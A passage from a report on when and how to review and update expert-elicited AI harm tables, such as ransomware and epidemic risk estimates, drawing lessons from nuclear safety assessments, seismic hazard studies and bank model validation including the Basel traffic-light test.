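Fifteen years of this did not keep the whole model current. In 2009 the Dutch regulator suspected that the level 2 part had fallen behind and asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for a review. Nine experts spent two weeks on it in September 2010 and raised 134 issues. Of these, 29 did not apply and only three were of high importance, and the experts judged the PRA suitable for its uses. But level 2 had hardly changed since the early 1990s, and its supporting analyses no longer met current standards. A log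 of changes can't replace an occasional outside review, because a new pump prompts somebody to revise the model of that pump, but nothing similar prompts anyone to revisit an old method.

The reviewers also found that the ranking of human actions by importance had changed. In 2006 the team had analysed the top 25 in detail. As the model changed, other actions entered the top 25, including some that had never been analysed in detail, so the team analysed almost 200. The ranking of steps in a ransomware table could change too. If AI made it nearly certain that attackers get into a network, the total would depend more on later steps such as ransom negotiations, which SaferAI estimated from a poorly matched benchmark.

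### A small earthquake study before a large one

Large earthquakes are too rare at any one site for analysts to count, so analysts have to rely on experts. In the 1980s, two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States used expert assessments and reached significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how to run such studies.

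The committee defined four levels of study, of increasing complexity and cost. At every level, participants have set roles, evaluate the existing evidence, build a model that includes the uncertainty, and write down their reasons. Independent experts review the work throughout. Levels 3 and 4 involve more experts and a series of workshops. The result is a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed each of a range of strengths. Its two main inputs are a model of where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how large they are, and a model of how strongly they shake the ground at the site.

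NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, treat any such study as a snapshot of what people knew at the time. Chapter 4 sets out what to do when the snapshot may be out of date. If a level 3 or 4 study exists, analysts first do a level 1 study of the same hazard, using whatever data, models and methods are now available. This is a complete study with its own results, so they end up with new numbers to compare and not just a list of recent publications. They then compare its inputs and results with the old study on six decision factors. The last column of this table adapts the factors to harm tables and is not part of NRC's guidance:

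| Decision factor | What analysts check in an earthquake study | Equivalent for a harm table |
|---|---|---|
| Data, models and methods | What has become available since the old study | New AI systems, tests, trials and incidents |
| Inputs to the hazard analysis | Whether the new information changes the source or shaking models, including their uncertainty | Whether it changes any step's probability or the spread between experts |
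| Mean hazard results | Whether the calculated hazard changes significantly | Whether the harm estimate changes in the rows people use |
| Technical bases | Whether the arguments behind the inputs still stand, even if the result is the same | Whether the experts' recorded reasons still hold |
| Current design basis | How the new hazard compares with the shaking the plant's design allows for | How the new estimate compares with the one behind current safeguards |
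| Risk or performance goals | Whether the resulting risk would exceed the plant's target | Whether expected harm would exceed what the company or regulator accepts |

Reviewers can use the factor on technical bases to catch errors that cancel out in a running total. If geologists find that a fault is longer than they thought, while new recordings show that shaking weakens faster with distance, the calculated hazard might not change. But the old study would be right only by accident, and the next discovery could change the estimate substantially.

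The comparison can end in five ways. If the old study still represents the range of interpretations that specialists could defend, its owners keep it. If the only fault is a nontechnical error in the documents, they correct it openly without a new study. If a regional study lacks detail about one site, they refine it by adding that detail. If new information affects a few components, such as the catalogue of past earthquakes, they revise those components at level 2 or 3, after considering the effect on the others. If many components need changing, or the changes greatly affect the hazard, they replace the study at level 3 or 4.

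Most of this practice would suit a harm table. The organiser could correct a misprinted probability in an afternoon, refine a table about ordinary firms for use by hospitals, or revise only the ransom figures. But NRC gives no explicit rule for when a difference is significant. It leaves that to expert judgement and relies on thorough documentation so that others can challenge the judgement. The organiser of a harm table should instead set a threshold in advance, as they would for a re-elicitation trigger.

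### Whether a changed hazard changes a decision

The Department of Energy requires its nuclear facilities to review their assessments of earthquakes and other natural hazards at least every ten years. Its guidance listed general criteria for deciding on an update but no step-by-step method. Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues (2016), in *Proposed Risk-Informed Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology*, developed one for Idaho National Laboratory. They kept the department's four existing criteria and added three about safety, because a facility's safety depends on how much shaking it can withstand as well as on how much it is likely to get. The seven criteria amount to these questions:

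1. Are there new data, models or methods that could matter?
2. Do they justify changing the inputs?
3. Have the technical bases changed?
4. Has the calculated hazard changed significantly?
5. Does the facility's design allow for more shaking than the current hazard estimate at the probability specified for design?
6. Does it allow for more shaking than current standards would require of a new facility?
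7. Does the facility's own risk meet the agreed objectives?

Reviewers begin with a level 1 or 2 study. If they find nothing new, or nothing that justifies changing the inputs, the review ends, the old study stays in place and the ten-year period restarts. The same happens if neither the hazard nor its technical bases have changed. Otherwise, reviewers consider the questions about safety.

A higher hazard estimate doesn't always mean a facility is unsafe, because designers leave a margin. In the least demanding of the method's three categories, they design for a level of shaking that has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, but the target for unacceptable performance is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The facility is therefore supposed to survive most earthquakes that exceed its design level. If it is stronger than the design required, it may still meet the target after the hazard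 estimate rises.

Harm tables could use the same test. Suppose a company will add a safeguard once the table implies more than $150 million of damage a year. Raising the estimate from $110 million to $130 million would not change that decision, but raising it from $145 million to $155 million would, even though the second change is smaller. Kammerer and colleagues recommend that the facility and its regulator agree on the risk objectives at the start of the assessment. Otherwise, either side could choose a limit to suit the result.

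If the old study's documentation is too thin for a comparison, the method also requires reviewers to answer the first four questions as if something had changed. Missing records would therefore count against a harm table. Kammerer and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier NRC guidance against asking experts to guess values that a project could reasonably measure. An organiser unsure whether a new model has reached the next row should test the model before asking anyone's opinion.

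The small study never becomes the new hazard study, even when it shows that the old one is wrong. Kammerer and colleagues want the greater assurance of a level 3 study before anyone uses the figures for design. If the new shaking estimate is well above what the design allows for, they suggest interim safety measures like those NRC asked power plants to consider after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

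The laboratory has tried the method on its own site. *Assessing the need for an update of a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* reports a level 1 study there and applies the first six criteria to example facilities with three different safety targets. Some examples led to an update and others did not, so the procedure can at least distinguish between cases. The trial left out the seventh criterion, the facility's actual risk, which is the most direct test of whether a decision should change.

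For power plants, NRC uses numerical thresholds for part of this judgement. As NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* explains, staff compare new shaking estimates first with each plant's design and then with the estimates made after Fukushima. If the new estimates exceed the design and are more than 10% above the post-Fukushima ones, staff calculate the change in the frequency of core damage. They stop if the average change is below 1 in 100,000 per year and analyse the risk further if it is above. This avoids a full analysis for plants where the new information makes little difference, but more than three years still passed between NRC presenting its plans in December 2019 and the first site reports coming out in May 2023.

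### A shared model without a full update

Since 2012, nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States have used the same model of where earthquakes start, produced by a consortium of regulators, utilities and federal agencies. Its earthquake catalogue ends in 2008, more than three years before the model came out. The model was still in use fourteen years after its release, when Arcos and Coppersmith (2026) argued at an April conference, in *Should the CEUS SSC Model Be Updated?*, that it needed a comprehensive update.

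They point to a 2011 earthquake at Mineral, Virginia, a 2020 earthquake at Sparta, North Carolina, and a large rise in human-caused earthquakes. Researchers have also found traces of older earthquakes and proposed new ways to convert between magnitude scales. The US Geological Survey's 2023 hazard map includes earthquake sources that the 2012 model lacks.

Judged by NRC's six factors, this shows that new data and methods exist and that the inputs are likely to change. It doesn't show how much the calculated hazard would change at any given site, or that the model's hazard figures are badly wrong. Engineers have also reviewed new information each time they applied the model to a site, so the sites haven't relied only on figures from 2012.

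Nobody has systematically updated the whole model. Under the Idaho method, an engineer who finds that the regional model is wrong can't fix it for everyone, because any change made as part of a site study creates a separate model for that site. Each owner has a reason to pay for work on its own site, but a regional update needs a group to pay for something they share. Arcos and Coppersmith suggest forming another consortium, in part because companies are looking for sites for new reactors.

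Harm tables could easily end up in the same position. If ten AI companies relied on one ransomware table, each might adjust it for its own products without paying for a new elicitation, leaving ten different versions under one name. A compulsory review date would not solve this, because all ten companies could find the table out of date without anyone being responsible for replacing it. Whoever publishes a shared table should name an owner and set aside money for the next elicitation when they publish it.

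### What carries over to AI harm tables

The nuclear intervals are far too long for AI. Between 2012 and 2026, knowledge of faults in the eastern United States changed much more than the faults themselves, with the main exception being the rise in earthquakes that people cause. AI systems themselves change within months. At Cybench's 2025 pace, a score of 35% would pass 99.9% in less than four years, so the benchmark would stop being useful before a table on a four-year cycle was replaced. The nuclear practice of reviewing before repeating the elicitation is more useful for AI than its timing. By the cost formula for the maximum age, a review that reliably detects a stale table at a quarter of the cost of a new elicitation is worth doing twice as often.

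Nuclear analysts also have better data. Pumps and valves fail often enough, across enough plants, for analysts to replace many guesses with counts. Borssele used NRC data on failures that hit several components at once. A ransomware table has a few inputs of this kind, such as the number of active groups and the average payment, which an organiser can update from annual surveys. But nobody has a comparable record of how often AI helps a gang gain administrator rights.

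Even simple maintenance can make a harm table inconsistent. SaferAI's baseline gives criminals a 60% chance of getting into a network without AI. Suppose the experts put the chance with AI at 75% in one row, and later data raise the baseline to 80%. The table would then imply that AI makes attackers less likely to succeed. One temporary fix is to shift the row's log-odds by the same amount as the baseline's, in this case 0.98, which raises the row from 75% to 89%.

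That correction assumes that AI still helps attackers as much as the experts thought. It also counts AI's help twice if the baseline rose because criminals had started using AI. A PRA needs data on the plant as it is, which the plant's records provide. A baseline without AI is getting harder to estimate from crime statistics, because they increasingly mix attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. Until investigators can separate the two, the organiser should mark such adjustments as provisional and have experts check them at the next review.

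For the small study, three experts could estimate only the row now in use and the one above it. With ten quantities to estimate, as in the ransomware study, they would produce 60 sets of figures per round, compared with the 450 that nine experts produced by filling in five rows. The cost would fall proportionally less, but an organiser who kept three reviewers on call could also save some of the effort of finding and briefing people.

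A panel this small can easily raise a false alarm. Even the two groups in SaferAI's pilot, answering at the same time, disagreed widely. If three new reviewers give 35% where the table has 55%, the gap may only reflect who was asked. SSHAC studies reduce this problem by having participants represent the range of views that specialists could defend, not just their own. Reviewers of a harm table should do the same, and say which new evidence, if any, puts the right answer outside the old range. This will be harder for them than for seismologists, because they have few measurements to constrain the range. If they can't name any such evidence, a different median is a weak reason to order a new elicitation.

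Users still need a figure during the weeks that a new elicitation takes. The Idaho rule against designing from a small study makes sense for a building that may stand for decades. An AI company can tighten its safeguards within days and loosen them again later, so it has less reason to wait. Until the new table is ready, the company could act on the old figure or the reviewers' figure, whichever is higher. The organiser would keep the reviewers' figure out of the table.

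## Testing the table against outcomes: banking practice

A bank can check its forecast of trading losses the next day, whereas an earthquake analyst may never learn whether a hazard estimate was right. Bank supervisors have therefore worked out in detail how to compare a model with actual outcomes and what to do when the model was wrong. Organisers of harm tables can use some of these methods, but the best-known banking test needs far more outcomes than a table of rare harms will ever have.

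### How a bank checks a model it already uses

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes how US banks should validate their models, which means checking that each one performs as expected. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The people who check a model should generally not be the ones who built it or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Revalidation means repeating the check on a model already in use.

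Reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, data and assumptions, including any judgement behind them. Staff use ongoing monitoring to check whether the inputs are still accurate and whether customers or markets have changed so much that the model no longer fits. Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with what happened afterwards. Most checks proposed so far for harm tables concern soundness or monitoring. A small panel that reviews the experts' recorded reasons is judging soundness, and a trigger is a form of monitoring.

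As part of monitoring, banks compare a model with an alternative. SaferAI could compare its human and simulated experts, whose estimates of the increase in damage sometimes differed more than tenfold. The Federal Reserve and OCC point out that such a gap doesn't show which model is wrong, and that a close match can give false comfort. That risk applies to simulated experts because the language model may have learned from the same publications as the human experts.

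Banks also track overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or change a model's output. If overrides are frequent, or usually improve on the output, the model probably needs rebuilding. An AI company could keep the same record with very little effort. If its safety staff regularly act on a higher probability than the table gives, they no longer trust the table, and the organiser should ask why without waiting for the next review.

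### The end of the yearly review in US guidance

In the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued with a letter known as SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". A review could simply confirm earlier work if reviewers decided that the model was working as intended and the existing validation was sufficient. Full validation was a bigger job, and the agencies thought banks should generally repeat it at a fixed interval, but they didn't say how long. They also suggested that a bank's list of models should state how long each one was likely to remain valid, which amounts to an expiry date.

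On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The new letter, SR 26-2, contains the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and sets no fixed period. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. How often staff report on its performance depends on the kind of model, its importance to the bank, and whether new data or methods have appeared.

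The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for non-compliance "alone". They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly.

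The case for flexibility is that banks differ. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another with different risks or a different purpose for its model. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, adds that banks had spent heavily on periodic validation. Industry feedback and the OCC's own comments suggested that people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that it did not require annual model validation.

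The best arguments for a fixed period come from guidance that the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011 and later withdrew. The agencies warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, and that a bank might make costly decisions with an outdated credit model before its performance visibly worsened. A fixed date requires somebody to check the model before problems show. The agencies also noted that model users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them.

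Banks and examiners do not yet have detailed rules for AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still face up to the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need.

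In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may adapt the frequency of its checks to the possible consequences of a failure and how fast the system changes. Its monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This framework isn't binding either, and the OCC (2026) intends to update it regularly.

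A harm table needs a fixed date more than most bank models do. A large bank has many models, and a yearly review of the unimportant ones is largely wasted, but a harm table may be the main basis for a company's safeguards. A company that benefits from a low estimate has little reason to question it, and several years without a disaster won't show that it was too low. The considerations in SR 26-2 still help in choosing the period. The formula for the maximum age already accounts for two of them, the pace of change and how much depends on the result.

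### The yearly minimum in EU law

EU law sets minimum review frequencies for banks that use their own credit models. These banks sort borrowers into grades and estimate a probability of default for each grade, much as users of a harm table match an AI model to a row. *Article 173 Integrity of assignment process*, part of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, requires banks to review each borrower's grade at least once a year. They must review high-risk borrowers more often and assign a new grade when important information arrives. Someone who doesn't benefit directly from the lending decision must carry out or approve the review. Article 179 of the same regulation requires banks to review their estimates of default and loss at least once a year.

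These rules combine a maximum age with a trigger, and they separate a borrower's grade from the figures attached to that grade. A harm table needs the same separation because, for example, a model may belong in a different row after testers correct a faulty benchmark, even though every figure in the table is still correct.

### The Basel traffic-light test

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, has a test that ties consequences directly to outcomes for banks that use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. Each day the model produces a figure, the 99% value at risk, that the bank's loss should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a bigger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average.

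The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* divides the results into three zones. The last two columns of this table use probabilities from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses exceed the limit on 3% of days |
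|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

In the green zone, the supervisor generally does nothing. In the amber zone, the bank can present more information about its model, and the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or bans the model.

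The committee decided against a single threshold because none would work well. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject about one in nine accurate models. Raising the threshold to ten would miss more than three quarters of the models whose losses exceed the limit three times as often as they should. The amber zone is for results that could easily come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

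The multipliers are meant to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's limit covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a true 99% limit is about 1.13 times as high, and multiplying the base multiplier of 1.50 by 1.13 gives about 1.70.

If either the day's result or the model's limit is unavailable, that day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by failing to measure. The bank must also explain every exception in writing. Harm tables could use both rules.

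This version of the test has been in the Basel framework since January 2023, but it binds banks only where national authorities adopt it. In the US rule (Federal Reserve, 2021), the multiplier also starts to rise at five exceptions and peaks at ten, but it ranges from 3.00 to 4.00. These figures may soon change. In *Bowman*, Schroeder (2026) reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote that month on new Basel capital rules for larger banks.

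### Why a quiet decade settles almost nothing

The Basel test depends on getting 250 results a year. A table about epidemics gets one, and it is nearly always "no epidemic". The biosecurity experts' median estimates were 0.3% a year as a baseline and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. The chances of ten years without an epidemic are:

- at 0.3% a year, 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.97
- at 1.5% a year, 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

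Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.13 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would then be 53% confident in the lower one. It would take about 247 quiet years, or ln 20 ÷ ln(0.997/0.985), for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The Basel test uses a similar number of observations, but they are daily rather than yearly.

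No row will have even ten years of outcomes, because each row describes AI of a certain strength and the best models soon reach the strength described in the next row. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, but the table is meant to help prevent epidemics.

Ransomware attacks are common enough to count, but the count is hard to interpret. SaferAI's baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year. If attacks were independent, the standard deviation would be about √128 ≈ 11, so a doubling would be obvious within a year. But SaferAI's plausible range for the number of criminal groups was 1 to 40. That range alone puts the expected number of successes between 13 and 512. A count of 256 could mean that AI had doubled the attackers' success rate, or that there had been twenty groups all along instead of ten.

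### What can be tested instead

Banks have a similar problem with models that forecast many years ahead. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told them to supplement long-run testing of such models with tests over shorter periods, using "early warning" measures that begin soon after a model comes into use.

In its new guidance, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve leaves out this advice but still notes that quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies substantially on it. This applies directly to harm tables, so the organiser of one needs outcomes that arrive soon and depend on the same judgement.

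#### Steps on the way to the harm

Testers can have a model attempt a single step of an attack many times. Suppose a table puts criminals' chance of getting into a network at 75% with AI and 60% without it. About 60 independent attempts would distinguish those figures with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

A good result for one step doesn't validate the total, because the steps are multiplied together and an error in any other step changes the total. A bad result does show which estimate to reopen. The main weakness is that the tests may be unrealistic. For example, a simulated network may have nobody watching for intruders, so testers should reproduce the defences that the organisers recorded with the table.

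#### Trial results

Before researchers publish an uplift trial, the organiser can ask the experts to predict its result. This checks their beliefs about how far AI's ability on tests carries over to real work, which much of the table depends on. The experts need to know which model the participants used and how skilled the participants were. Otherwise, their predictions may be wrong only because they imagined a different model or different participants.

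One wrong forecast, such as experts' overestimate of AI's help in the laboratory trial, is a poor reason to lower every figure in a table. But several errors in the same direction would justify asking for new estimates.

#### Incident counts

Failed attempts at rare harms may be frequent enough to count. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred attempts to cause an epidemic succeeds. An annual risk of 1.5% then implies 1.5 attempts a year, and a risk of 0.3% implies 0.3. If investigators detected every attempt, two and a half years without one would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. If they detected only one in ten, evidence that strong would take 25 years, still far less than the 247 years needed when counting only epidemics.

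This comparison tests only the number of attempts. If AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed without encouraging more people to try, the risk rises while the count stays the same. Investigators would also have to record how far each attempt got.

#### The experts' short-range forecasts

Each expert could also forecast twenty quantities that will be known within a year, giving an 80% interval for each. For a ransomware table, these might include the average payment in the next annual survey, the number of active groups and the best score on the table's benchmark. If an expert is well calibrated, about four of the twenty results would fall outside the intervals.

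The Basel method for setting the zones works here too. The amber zone begins at the number of misses where an accurate forecaster's chance of having that many or fewer first reaches 95%, and the red zone where it reaches 99.99%. For twenty forecasts, that gives:

| Misses out of 20 | Zone | Chance if intervals are right 80% of the time | Chance if they are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
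| 0–6 | Green | 91% | 25% |
| 7–11 | Amber | 9% | 69% |
| 12 or more | Red | 0.01% | 6% |

Experts can easily be this overconfident. In the AI Digest survey, only 57.7% of the intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the result. The test would detect such overconfidence about three times out of four. An expert would have to be grossly overconfident to reach the red zone, so an organiser should treat amber as enough reason for a review.

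The calculation assumes that the twenty results are independent, but results about AI often aren't, as the linked misses in the 2022 tournament showed. The organiser should therefore spread the questions across crime, prices, policing and AI.

A bad result is more informative than a good one. Experts whose intervals for next year's ransom payments are too narrow have probably made the same mistake in the table, so the organiser should ask them to reconsider their ranges there. Short-run accuracy wouldn't help anyone choose between 0.3% and 1.5% for a rare harm, because in the 2022 tournament it was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk.

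### Using a table that has failed or that nobody has tested

When a bank's model no longer performs as expected, staff can rebuild it, adjust it or apply an overlay, which corrects the model's output without changing the model. An overlay on a ransomware table might double the listed recovery costs until the next elicitation. The organiser should record the overlay's size, reason and end date. Basel supervisors can base their multiplier on a count of exceptions, but the organiser of a harm table will rarely have such a count. Without one, the overlay is an expert judgement, and the organiser should label it as such.

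The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that an overlay based on an extreme point of a distribution may not be cautious if the distribution itself is wrong. The advice to use the upper end of the experts' range when a model reaches a speculative row has this weakness, because the upper end may still be too low if the experts were overconfident. The agencies also warned that too much caution can lead users to discount a model's results, and that some banks might treat it as a substitute for improving the model.

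When a model had serious faults, the 2011 guidance recommended that banks stop using it or permit it only under very tight constraints until they had fixed it. The Basel rules are more precise and require a trading desk to stop using its own model if, within twelve months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% limit or more than 30 at a 97.5% limit. The desk must then calculate its capital by the standardised approach set out in the rules.

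Harm tables have no standard method to fall back on, so a company should choose a fallback when it adopts the table. It could apply the safeguards it had planned for the next row down, which describes stronger AI. It could also limit what it uses the table for, since a doubtful table might still be good enough to justify adding safeguards, but not removing them.

Banks sometimes need to use a model before anyone has validated it. SR 26-2 allows this in cases such as an urgent business need, provided that staff pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people who rely on it, and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The speculative rows of a harm table are likewise always unvalidated when an AI model first reaches them.

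In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted temporary exceptions to come with controls, such as a timeline for finishing the validation. A harm table could give reviewers four weeks from the day a model reaches a speculative row. Until they finish, the organiser could update the whole model's inputs monthly instead of quarterly, and the company could refuse to relax any safeguard because of that row. If the four weeks pass without a review, the row should expire.

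## Repeating the elicitation

A new elicitation takes about eight weeks, so users have no valid harm table for a while after the old one fails its review. The organiser must decide what users may do with the old table in the meantime, which questions to ask again and whom to ask. Afterwards, the organiser must work out whether the estimates changed because experts changed their minds or because different experts answered.

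### What to do with the expired table

If nobody decides whether a new estimate replaces the old one, people go on using the old figures. In 2008 experts completed a new estimate of the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. A Yucca Mountain Project fact sheet archived in January 2009 still gave the 1996 estimate of about one chance in 63 million a year. The two estimates were close, so this did little harm, but readers could not have learned that from the fact sheet.

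Withdrawing the table is the only way to stop people relying on figures that reviewers think are wrong. But a company still has to choose its safeguards, and without a table its staff may fall back on the figures they remember.

Letting people use the table with wider ranges keeps whatever it still gets right. In the AI Digest survey, only 57.7% of the 80% intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the result, which gives a rough idea of how much wider the ranges should be. If errors follow a normal distribution, those intervals needed to be 1.6 times as wide (1.28 ÷ 0.80). Applying that factor on the log-odds scale would change a range of 40% to 70% around an estimate of 55% to 32% to 77%. The estimate would stay at 55%, so wider ranges help little if new evidence points strongly in one direction.

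The organiser could also tell everyone to use the most cautious row, whatever model they are worried about. This gives a company a reason to pay for a new elicitation quickly, since it must pay for extra safeguards until then. But the most cautious row usually describes the strongest AI, so it has the least evidence behind it. A company that finds the figure absurd may ignore the whole table.

No single status suits every use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may call for upper-bound estimates, while a rough ranking may be enough for choosing which defences to improve first. It also matters whether a company can reverse its decision. METR (2026) published a researcher's argument that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can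 tighten its safeguards later, but not if it can't take the release back. For an expired harm table, that suggests rules like these:

| Decision | Status of the expired table |
|---|---|
| Ranking which defences to improve first | Usable with wider ranges |
| Adding a safeguard | Usable, reading from the upper end of the wider range |
| Removing a safeguard | Withdrawn |
| Releasing a model's weights | Most cautious row only |

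### Which estimates to ask for again

Fully repeating the ransomware elicitation would require each expert to give fifty sets of figures per round, many of which hardly affect the total. Murray and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis to find the inputs whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimated risk. The organiser varies one input at a time from its lowest to its highest plausible value and recalculates the damage.

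SaferAI's baseline shows why the result can be lopsided. A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how much any one step can add:

| Input | Baseline | Highest value | Effect on annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 100% | × 1.7 |
| Running code | 50% | 100% | × 2.0 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 100% | × 1.4 |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 100% | × 1.5 |
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 40 | × 4.0 |

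The number of groups matters more than any of these steps, and it can also fall to 1, which would cut the damage by 90%. Murray and colleagues used a similar shortcut in the original study by not asking about AI's effect on any step with a baseline of at least 85%. AI could raise the total by at most 18% through such a step.

Each reopened input needs new estimates for every row, so reopening four inputs out of ten would take 20 sets of figures instead of 50. The organiser may also have to reopen the step that follows, because each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. For example, if AI lets unskilled gangs break into networks, the average gang that gets in will be less skilled, and its chance of gaining administrator rights may fall.

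Somebody should still check the figures that the organiser carries over. SaferAI once tested whether a reviewer would catch wrong figures. It falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent the full set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert.

#### How Yucca Mountain's analysts chose what to investigate

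In 1996, ten volcano experts estimated the yearly chance that rising magma would cut through the repository at Yucca Mountain. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives their range as one in 10 million to one in 10 billion, with a mean of 1.6 in 100 million. Three years later, an aerial magnetic survey suggested there might be more buried volcanoes nearby than the panel had allowed for. According to *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, a sensitivity study found that young volcanoes hidden east of the mountain could make the hazard ten times as high.

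The Department of Energy started a new elicitation in 2004 and also paid to collect more evidence. A more detailed survey by helicopter found 33 magnetic anomalies, and the department planned to drill into ten of them, giving priority to those that could change the hazard estimate most. Most of the buried volcanic rock turned out to be much older than feared, and none of the young volcanoes lay to the east.

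In *Development of Volcanic Hazard Analysis Methodologies for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, Coppersmith describes the 2008 update as a completely new study, done at the most demanding of the four SSHAC levels. The feared tenfold increase did not appear. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports a new distribution that overlapped the old one but was broader, running from about 6 in 10 billion at the 5th percentile to 1 in 10 million at the 95th. It widened partly because the experts considered more ways volcanism might work. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly, which can happen when experts put more weight on both extremes, since very high values pull up the mean but not the median.

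Nine years passed between the first survey and the new estimate, but the drilling had dealt with the main worry before the experts finished.

### Steps or totals

Researchers disagree about how far to break a risk down. SaferAI asks experts about each step of an attack and calculates the damage, while the biosecurity surveys ask directly for the yearly risk of an epidemic.

Murray and colleagues argue that splitting an estimate into steps gives experts smaller questions, which are easier to answer, and shows where the risk comes from. Separate steps also make updates easier, because an organiser can reopen one step, or test it in a trial, without changing the rest. A direct estimate doesn't show why experts disagree, and their answers can differ widely. In one survey on large disease outbreaks, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

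On the other hand, experts who estimate the total directly can allow for things that a list of steps leaves out. Murray and colleagues concede that their model doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more criminals would presumably attack if attacks succeeded more often. Firms would also spend more on defence if their losses rose sharply. Experts may also picture different methods for the same step, in which case the combined figure doesn't describe any attack that could happen.

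Finer steps also require more assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most models treat all the inputs as independent. Some people at their workshop doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile with so little data. Errors in the same direction also compound. If experts overestimate each of ten multiplied inputs by 10%, the result is about 2.6 times the correct value.

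There is a good case for asking experts for totals, because they can agree on the steps and still disagree about the result. Experts who accept every probability in a table but reject the damage it implies disagree with the organiser's model, which they weren't asked about. But without the steps, an organiser who sees a total change can't tell what to investigate.

Asking for both adds little work. A total for each of five rows adds five sets of figures to the existing fifty. Experts should give each total first, before they see any calculation, and then compare it with the total their steps imply. If an expert's steps imply $300 million a year but their direct guess is $120 million, one step might contain a mistake, or the expert might expect firms to respond in a way the model ignores. For a quick check between elicitations, the total for the row in use is probably enough.

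### The same experts or new ones

Experts who answered last time already know the procedure, and any change in their answers is a change of opinion. But they may stick to their old figures to stay consistent, and may have fallen behind on AI. New experts have no earlier answer to defend, but they can differ from the old panel for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculated in *Scalable Delphi* that the two groups in SaferAI's pilot, answering the same questions at the same time, differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

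The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives some idea of how much the same people's forecasts change over time. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. This scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

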